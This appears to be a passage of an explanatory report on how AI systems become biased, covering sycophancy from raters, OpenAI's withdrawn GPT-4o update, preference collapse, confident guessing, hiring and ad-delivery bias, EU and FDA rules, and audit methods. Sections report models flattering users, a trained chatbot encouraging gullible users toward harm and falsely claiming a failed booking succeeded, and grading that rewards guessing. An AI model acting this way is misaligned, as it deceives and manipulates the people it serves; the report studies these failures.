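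Raters' reasons for preferring an answer also seem to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't win too often where a correction is needed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone other than the user rate the answers would also help, since people who share a misconception tend to prefer answers that confirm it.

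Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, each with a judge that either emphasised one of 20 qualities or favoured its opposite. They had picked qualities that seemed likely to reward flattery. For all 20, emphasising the quality produced more inappropriate agreement than favouring its opposite, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%, and the gap widened as training went on. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effects went in both directions.

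### Why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

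The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this reward probably amplified the flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

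An example with invented numbers shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the honest one. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.14 overall. With λ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model gives the honest answer 80% of the time. If user feedback's weight rises to 50% while both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the model gives the honest answer only 27% of the time.

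OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem partly because some of them measured the same thing as the new reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

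OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Training on users' approval

Training on user feedback can teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Only 2% of them were gullible, meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged them. The model learned to encourage those users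 while still giving the others appropriate advice.

The formula helps explain why the majority's ratings didn't override those of such a small minority. Suppose harmful encouragement scores one point above good advice with 2% of users and one point below it with everyone else. If the model couldn't tell the users apart, encouragement would score 0.96 points lower on average, and training would nearly eliminate it. But if the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to, the formula applies to each kind separately, and low scores from the 98% don't discourage harmful encouragement of the 2%. In the experiment, background notes described the gullible users' character, although the model still learned to target them when the notes didn't explicitly call them gullible. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting, because the model usually has no information about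 them.

Users' approval can also rest on false information. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to disapprove. This is hard to defend as satisfying a legitimate preference, since the users would presumably have objected if they had known the truth.

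Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding conventional safety data to the training had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up to three-quarters of the total. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the harmful models, and adding safety data could even improve the models' scores.

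The study's main weakness is that language models simulated all the users. The researchers also chose how the gullible ones would respond. They argue that companies should still worry if even a small fraction of real users give similar feedback.

### Minority opinions

Some questions have no correct answer, and for these a model can be biased by giving the same answer too often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, where a trained model almost completely ignores what a minority of raters prefer. This can happen even if the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting behavior, the trained model will give that answer every time.

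The penalty prevents this but carries over bias from the starting model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to suggest a drink. Raters prefer tea to coffee 60 to 40, but the starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the trained model suggests tea only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. With λ = 0.1, it suggests tea 86% of the time. A λ of about 0.16 would reproduce the 60–40 split, but a question with different starting odds would need a different λ.

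Very uneven starting odds seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues had two small models each write pairs of answers to the same question, the models often assigned one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other. This may be because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, which makes any particular long answer much less probable than a short one.

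Xiao and colleagues' remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to minus the logarithm of an answer's probability. An answer's new probability is then proportional to exp(score), whatever the starting model, so the chatbot would suggest tea 60% of the time. Used alone, the bonus can fail badly, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than sensible ones and the reward model has learned little about them. One of the two models produced text that was hundreds of times less predictable per word than its text after standard training. The researchers solved this by giving the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This version brought the two models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to those of the reward model than standard training did, but did not match them exactly.

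Whether a chatbot should match the split in people's preferences depends on the question. A chatbot that always suggests tea will please 60% of people, while one that suggests tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time will please only 52%. But if the chatbot advises a restaurant on its menu or describes public opinion, reporting only the majority's taste would be misleading. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Asking users what they want could serve both tea and coffee drinkers better than choosing at random, although a chatbot that adapts to its users may also flatter them more.

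### Typical answers

Raters can also make a model repetitive without preferring any particular opinion. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people prefer text that seems familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes repetitive output to this *typicality bias* in the preference data as well as to the training algorithm.

Suppose a model knows five equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. Raters choose the most familiar joke over the least familiar 55% of the time, and each joke's score is 0.1 times the logarithm of its starting probability. With λ = 0.1, training squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The two most common jokes go from 70% of the total to 88%, while the rarest drops from 5% to below 1%. No rater wanted less variety,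 and each may have had a good reason for preferring a familiar joke. Raters compare only two answers at a time, so they never see the loss of variety, which appears only across many answers.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, *verbalized sampling*, that needs no retraining. A user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The benefit may come mostly from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for a plain list of answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it scored 89.8% for coverage with a plain list and 84.3% with probabilities. A small Llama model scored 88.6% with a plain list and 89.8% with probabilities.

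### Confident guessing

A reward can create bias even when it isn't based on human preferences. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under this rule a model can never score better by admitting ignorance than by guessing, however unlikely its best guess is to be right. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

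Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses and averages 68 points, with 32 false answers. The other admits when it doesn't know, so it gives no false answers but scores 60 and ranks lower. If developers use the same scoring rule as a training reward, guessing on a hard question earns 0.2 points more on average than abstaining. The gap was the same in the flattery example, so with λ = 0.1 and even starting odds, a model that can't tell which guesses are right would end up guessing on these questions 88% of the time.

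These errors start before rewards are involved. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will make some mistakes even if all the text is true, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, we should expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, and preference training has reduced some kinds, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages models to state the remaining errors confidently.

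Kalai and colleagues propose changing the rules of existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is three points. (The paper lists two, but its formula gives three.) The model that always guesses would then score 68 − 96 = −28, while the one that abstains when unsure would still score 60. Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

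Stating the threshold openly matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone brainstorming may prefer a guess that is right a fifth of the time to no answer, which a threshold of zero would allow. A doctor checking a dose would want a high threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't be enough, because developers would still compete on the main tests, where guessing raises scores.

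## Which deployment choices create or strengthen bias, and what does the law require?

The same model scores can lead to very different outcomes depending on how an organisation uses them. Suppose a model scores one job applicant 0.50 and another 0.51. If an employer divides opportunities in proportion to the scores, the first applicant gets 49.5% of them and the second gets 50.5%. If the employer always picks the higher scorer, the second gets all of them. A gap of 0.01 is often noise, and slightly different training data could have reversed it.

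Proportional allocation is less extreme in any one round, but it doesn't prevent a feedback loop. In the urn model of policing, the officer divided visits in proportion to past records, and all the patrols still ended up in one area.

### Where the cut-off falls

Many organisations accept everyone who scores above a cut-off. US regulators commonly judge the result by the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

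Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the second group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The table shows what happens as the employer raises the cut-off.

| First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.94 |
| 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

The model passes the four-fifths rule at the two lenient cut-offs and fails it at the two strict ones. The ratio can also hide a difference in rejections. In the first row, the two groups' selection rates are close, but members of the second group are a third more likely to be turned down.

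Pymetrics, the hiring vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, recommended 58% of applications at its standard cut-off score of 0.5. Some employers, however, saw the recommended applicants split into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or all applicants sorted into fifths. An employer that interviewed only the top fifth would be using a much stricter cut-off than the one in the study, and its impact ratios could be worse, but the published figures can't show whether they were.

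### Feedback, retraining and memory

An organisation also chooses whose reactions to record. Suppose a chatbot has two equally large groups of users. In the first group, 60% prefer brief answers and 10% of the group leave ratings. In the second, 20% prefer brief answers and 2% of the group leave ratings. For every 1,000 people in each group, the log contains 64 votes for brief answers and 56 for detailed ones, although 60% of all users prefer detailed answers. Training on this log would produce brief answers 79% of the time under the reward formula in the previous section, with λ = 0.1 and even starting odds.

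In hiring, the equivalent choice is whom the model should imitate. Each pymetrics client chose at least 50 of its current employees, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish them from random people in its own database by their results in online games. Such a model learns what sets those employees apart, which may not be what makes someone good at the job, and its training data doesn't show how rejected applicants would have performed. Adding people hired through the tool to the training examples would create a feedback loop, but the study doesn't report how often employers did this.

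How often an organisation retrains its model mainly affects how fast a feedback loop runs. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, one retraining opened a gap of 8 percentage points in predicted risk, and four would open a gap of 21. After a year, a lender that retrained quarterly would therefore have a gap of 21 points and one that retrained yearly would have a gap of 8, provided that defaults showed up within a quarter. Both gaps would eventually approach 25 points. Never retraining avoids the loop but leaves the model's original mistakes in place. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, such as Chaney and colleagues' comparison of recommenders that trained once with ones that trained every round. Field experiments that vary only the retraining schedule seem to be rare.

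Stored data can link decisions even without retraining. The vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for other applications within 330 days. To take an extreme case, suppose someone plays badly one day in five, and every model rejects them after a bad day and accepts them after a good one. With stored results, they have a 20% chance of being rejected for all ten jobs they apply for. If they played again on a different day for each job, the chance would be about one in ten million.

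The evidence is weaker for chatbots that remember their users. The hiring game and the experiment with simulated users by Williams and colleagues both suggest that access to past results or personal details can produce bias. OpenAI's withdrawn update changed both memory and training rewards, so we can't tell from it how much memory contributed to the flattery.

### Reviewers who follow the score

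Organisations often say that a person makes the final decision. That person's effect on bias depends on how often they depart from the tool's recommendations, and for whom. Suppose a tool recommends 58% of one group and 45% of another, an impact ratio of 0.78 (45 divided by 58). If recruiters always follow the tool, the ratio stays at 0.78. If they also shortlist a quarter of the people it rejected in each group, the selection rates become 68.5% and 58.8%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. If they shortlist a quarter of the rejected people in the first group only, the ratio falls to 0.66.

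A quarter is a realistic figure for small applicant pools. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. But the positions in their own data attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They did not observe the employers' final decisions. There is also little field evidence on whether recruiters rescue applicants from some groups more often than others, and in this example that determines whether review helps.

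### Advertisements for jobs and housing

Online advertising offers some of the clearest evidence of bias from deployment. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but the platform decides who within it sees the ad, usually by auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses to rank competing ads:

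**total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on a job ad with a quality score of zero, and the platform predicts that 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women will click. The ad is worth 2.1 cents when the user is a man and 1.9 cents when the user is a woman. If the rival ad is always worth 2 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. The effect is weaker in practice because rival values vary. If they are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 cents, the job ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, which is still a large gap from a small difference in predictions.

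Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether delivery was skewed. The ads had different content but the same target audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

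The pictures alone could cause a skew. In one test, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the two kinds of ads differently. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested. Those predictions presumably came from past behaviour, so part of the skew is inherited. But showing the ads to a random sample of the target audience would have removed most of the skew, so it is largely endogenous by the test in the first section.

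Price can also skew delivery. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and intended it to be gender-neutral. In 2019 they reported that over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were at least as likely as men to click on it, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. They attribute it to other advertisers competing hard for young women, which makes them more expensive to reach, so a system that minimises cost shows the ad to men. Consistent with this, Ali and colleagues found that identical ads reached audiences that were over 55% men with a very low budget and under 45% men with a high one.

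Facebook agreed in a 2019 settlement to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender and certain kinds of location. The settlement did not change ad delivery, the process by which Facebook's system chooses which people in the targeted audience see an ad. In June 2022, Meta agreed to change the delivery system to settle a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

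The new system compares the people who have seen an ad with those eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the bid for later viewers. Under the settlement, the mismatch is the share of *impressions* (single showings of an ad) that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a mismatch below 10% by gender, and 81% had to meet the same limit by estimated race.

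Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. They used ads for other products and switched the system on by declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad. In all 18 tests of race, the racial mismatch was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that used the system. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to it. Even so, the system clearly changed who saw the ads. The audience for a hair-product ad went from 60–65% Black without the system to 43–44% Black with it.

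Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect on them. When the researchers declared the same hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of the audience was Black. This result comes from one ad and three target audiences, so the test needs repeating, particularly because Ali and colleagues had found skew in job ads, among others.

Ads using the correction system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. The settlement allows this because it counts impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also counts ads equally, whatever their size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left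 out the largest 19% of ads, as the race target permits, 79% of impressions would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had done so.

### When employers share a model

If many employers use the same model or similar ones, they can repeat the same mistake about an applicant. Researchers call this an *algorithmic monoculture*. Bommasani and colleagues observed it directly in data that tracked 3.4 million people across employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. People who apply for ten positions may choose more selective ones, but repeated rejection was still more common than chance would produce when the researchers used each position's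 actual rejection rate.

They contrast this with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance (p = 0.69). The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the firms had few real differences to agree on, whether or not they shared software. Some of the agreement in the vendor's data could reflect real differences between applicants. The study of the vendor's data did not check whether the game results predicted performance at work.

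The researchers then had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people apply for only a few jobs. When the simulated applicants chose among positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had really applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

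Models from different companies can also agree. *Monocultural Biases*, a study from September 2026, tested language models from ten providers. It compared the *base* version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, with the *post-trained* version that people use. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two invented candidates and asked which to interview. They covered 76 occupations with ten pairs each, varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age in eight combinations, and repeated every choice 20 times.

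A candidate counted as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. The post-trained rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight demographic combinations. Age explained most of the difference, with the rate averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. In the one model family with intermediate versions available to examine, this shift arose during fine-tuning on example answers.

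However, most of the overall rise came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which isn't necessarily a fault. If ten perfect judges compared two candidates, they would all reject the same one, so this measure would count half of all candidates as excluded. The gap between age groups is therefore better evidence of bias than the 17.3%. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and they received short profiles instead of full CVs.

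Repeated rejection need not increase unemployment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives an example with 100 candidates and 90 firms that each have one job. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job hires someone lower on its list. But sharing a ranking can change who those ten are. If everyone competed again the next year, a shared and unchanged ranking would leave out the same ten people, while under unrelated rankings only about one person in 100 would miss out both times.

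### European law on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in explicitly mentioning feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures to deal with any remaining loops.

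This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duty was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. There is still no agreed measure of what "as far as possible" requires.

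Systems released before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining may not count as a significant design change, so a private employer might be able to keep using and retraining an older hiring tool without coming under Article 15.

The wording leaves other gaps. The rule on continued learning might not cover a European system like the UK's visa tool, whose feedback loop ran through officials. Cut-offs and top-score allocation can create bias without any loop, so the Act's other requirements and discrimination law have to address them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15 and interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. But a loop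 may cause no visible disruption, as in the two-group lending example.

Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, already applies. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. For developers and users of systems outside the high-risk category, and for organisations that only use high-risk systems, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. It allows them to look for bias but does not require them to.

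### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration deals with the same problem by approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and assesses the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

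How well this protects against feedback depends on the tests in the plan. The retrained kidney alarm described earlier would pass an accuracy test on recent records, even though it led the hospital to withdraw a treatment that worked. The tests would detect the problem only if the plan required the manufacturer to account for the effect of treatment, for example by estimating patients' risk without it.

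### What a one-time audit misses

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. City guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers for the audit, which can hide disparities in particular jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for both kinds of job, the pooled rates are identical, but in finance the impact ratio, here the Black rate divided by the white rate, is 0.67. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid disparities in real data too. Across all positions, the vendor recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested positions separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. That figure may be an undercount,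 because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers could not test positions where too few applicants had one.

A one-time audit also can't detect bias that develops later. An audit of the two-group lender before its first retraining would have found no gap in predicted risk. The AI Act's drafters had systems like this in mind when they required monitoring after release. According to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring helps providers address risks from systems that keep learning. But a provider that monitors only its own product still wouldn't detect when several companies' models reject the same applicants, so *Monocultural Biases* recommends that regulators compare biases across firms.

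## How can bias be measured when the system shapes the data?

An audit of an AI system usually starts with past cases that were kept out of the training data. The auditor compares the model's predictions with what happened in those cases and checks whether the errors differ between groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a bank that tests its loan model this way on repayment records. But the training and test records both cover only people who got a loan, so the test can't detect mistakes about anyone else.

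Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender from each of two groups, and 800 in each would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 45 |
| Repayment rate among approved borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 79% | 6% |

An auditor with only the loan records sees a 90% repayment rate in both groups and passes the model. Checking for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay, doesn't help. Everyone in the loan records was approved, so this rate is 100% for both groups whatever the lender does. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove both points in general in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They add that a model trained to close the gap among accepted people can learn to select people in a way that masks the real gap.

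The approval rates, 70% and 5%, can be compared without repayment data. But the lender could reply that group B is riskier, and its records contain nothing to disprove this. Approval rates also leave out people who never apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* points out that a firm's hires may look balanced compared with its applicants if women know not to apply there.

Real audits have the same limits. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined about 80,000 loans from a US online lender and found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to white, Hispanic or Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers were on average getting better interest rates for their actual risk. This finding covers only prices, because the audit could not assess whom the lender had turned away. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used data from CommBank, an Australian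 bank, in which disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans. An application from one of these regions was about 11% less likely to end in a loan than one from elsewhere. Some applicants may have declined the bank's offer, and the bank recorded defaults only on funded loans, so the records can't show whether higher risk justified the difference.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

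An auditor can use a second model to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in these guesses affect the measured gap between groups in the share of people who would repay:

**measured gap = true gap + (B's rejection rate × B's error) − (A's rejection rate × A's error)**

The error is the average amount by which the guesses for rejected people are too high. Suppose it is −20 percentage points in both groups, meaning the guesses are too low. The lender rejected 95% of group B, so B's estimated share falls by 19 points, from 80% to 61%. It rejected only 30% of group A, so A's estimated share falls by 6 points, from 80% to 74%. The auditor finds a 13-point gap between two equally creditworthy groups, although the second model's error is the same for both.

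Inverse probability weighting can estimate the error from accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. But if the lender accepts only 2% of a certain type of applicant, each accepted person stands in for 49 rejected ones, and a few unusual borrowers can change the estimate. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling everyone accepted under any earlier version of the lender's policy. Weighting still can't estimate the error for a type of applicant that no version ever accepted.

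### Evidence from outside the loop

Other methods use data that the system's normal decisions did not select, or compare cases that it treated differently for unrelated reasons.

| Method | What it can measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout: handle a random share of cases without the model | The overall effect of using the model | Decisions about other people don't affect the holdout |
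| Small random overrides: occasionally change a decision or prediction at random | Missing outcomes, or the effect of one prediction | Every type of case has a known chance of an override, which affects nobody else |
| Natural experiment: find decisions that changed by accident | The effect of the change on the cases involved | The accident had no other link to the outcome |
| Outside data, such as a survey | Errors and gaps in the system's own records | The survey measures the same thing accurately, and the system doesn't influence it |
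| Repeated runs from the same start | Whether differences arise during use | The runs don't influence one another |

Random overrides would quickly reveal the lender's mistake in the example. If it approved 400 of group B's rejected applicants at random, about 318 would repay, which puts the group's true repayment rate between roughly 76% and 83%. A lender that breaks even at 75% would know it had been turning away good customers.

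A lender has to vary the prediction, not just the decision, to find out whether a prediction affects its own outcome, for instance through a higher interest rate. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving different groups different predictions, comparing their outcomes, and treating a significant difference as a sign of feedback. It also derives how many cases the test needs and shows that feedback is undetectable with too few.

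To measure the feedback in the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, the lender could split each group in half at random and enter a 20% risk in its pricing system for one half and 25% for the other. In the group with few savings (β = 0.6), 32% of the first half and 35% of the second would default. The lender would need about 3,900 borrowers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. In the group with savings (β = 0.2), the rates would be 24% and 25%, and the lender would need about 29,000 in each half for the same chance. With 3,900, it would miss the feedback more than four times out of five.

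Randomising predictions person by person also misses part of the feedback loop, the effect of retraining, because both groups' outcomes are used to train the same next model. The Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign had this weakness. A cleaner test would divide the population into separate regions, each with its own model, then retrain some models on their own region's data and freeze the rest. Few organisations have enough regions to do this well, though.

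Natural experiments don't require deliberate randomisation. Jabri, for example, compared PredPol boxes that officers received with boxes they did not receive. Cut-offs can also provide natural experiments, since people just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, but the result may not hold for people far from it. Ordinary monitoring data are harder to interpret because, as Fybish and Susnjak note, methods based on observation alone can confuse the model's effect with other influences.

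Comparing repeated runs helped show that language models formed new stereotypes in the hiring game. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies a similar method to online platforms. Its AI agents operate copies of an artificial user that behave by the same rules but differ in one detail visible to the platform, such as age, gender or location. Real users are harder to compare because their viewing history reflects both their tastes and what the platform showed them. The agents' rules are fixed in advance, though agents may not react as people would. If every run moves in the same direction, comparing runs can't separate endogenous from inherited bias. Researchers then need a version without feedback, like the models that Wang and colleagues trained on human-written articles.

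### Estimating feedback strength from three models

A lender that has already retrained twice may be able to estimate β without an experiment. Hardt shows that if the retraining formula holds, each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the group with few savings, the first three predictions were 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and there was no penalty (δ = 0). The changes are 0.12 and 0.072, so

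**β = 0.072 / 0.12 = 0.6**

The stable signal is then 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the predictions will settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, or 50%. The lender can calculate this after only two retrainings, and can tell that 30 of those 50 percentage points come from its own influence.

The lender has to do this separately for each type of borrower. If the two groups are the same size and the lender uses Hardt's formula for a single shared β, it gets 0.56. That is nearly right for the group with few savings but far too high for the other group, whose β is 0.2.

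The method fails if the world is also changing. With no penalty and a constant β,

**next change = β × previous change + change in the stable signal**

Suppose a recession raises the stable signal from 0.2 to 0.23 before the second retraining. The third prediction becomes 0.422 instead of 0.392, and the ratio of the changes is 0.102/0.12 = 0.85. The lender would then calculate that everyone in the group will eventually default, when the true figure is 57.5%. The lender could also infer feedback where there is none. If β were zero and a worsening economy had produced default rates of 0.32 and then 0.392, the lender would see the same three numbers and again conclude that β was 0.6. Random overrides can distinguish these explanations, which three predictions alone can't, because both halves of the borrowers go through the same recession.

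The formula also leaves out chance, since it assumes that each model learns the default rate exactly. If the lender has 1,000 borrowers from the group in each round, the 95% confidence interval for β is about 0.25 to 0.95.

### Confidence intervals for a model that changes its data

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the data don't depend on the estimate. When a lender retrains, an error in one model changes the data that the next one learns from. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how such errors accumulate. For a model with one adjustable number,

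**variance of next model = g² × variance of current model + new sampling variance**

where g is how much the next model changes when the deployed one changes by one unit. In Hardt's formula, g is β/(1 + δ). If g is 0.6, the variance builds up to 1.56 times that of a single round. A supposed 95% interval that ignores the inherited part will be right only about 88% of the time. If g is 0.1, the difference is negligible.

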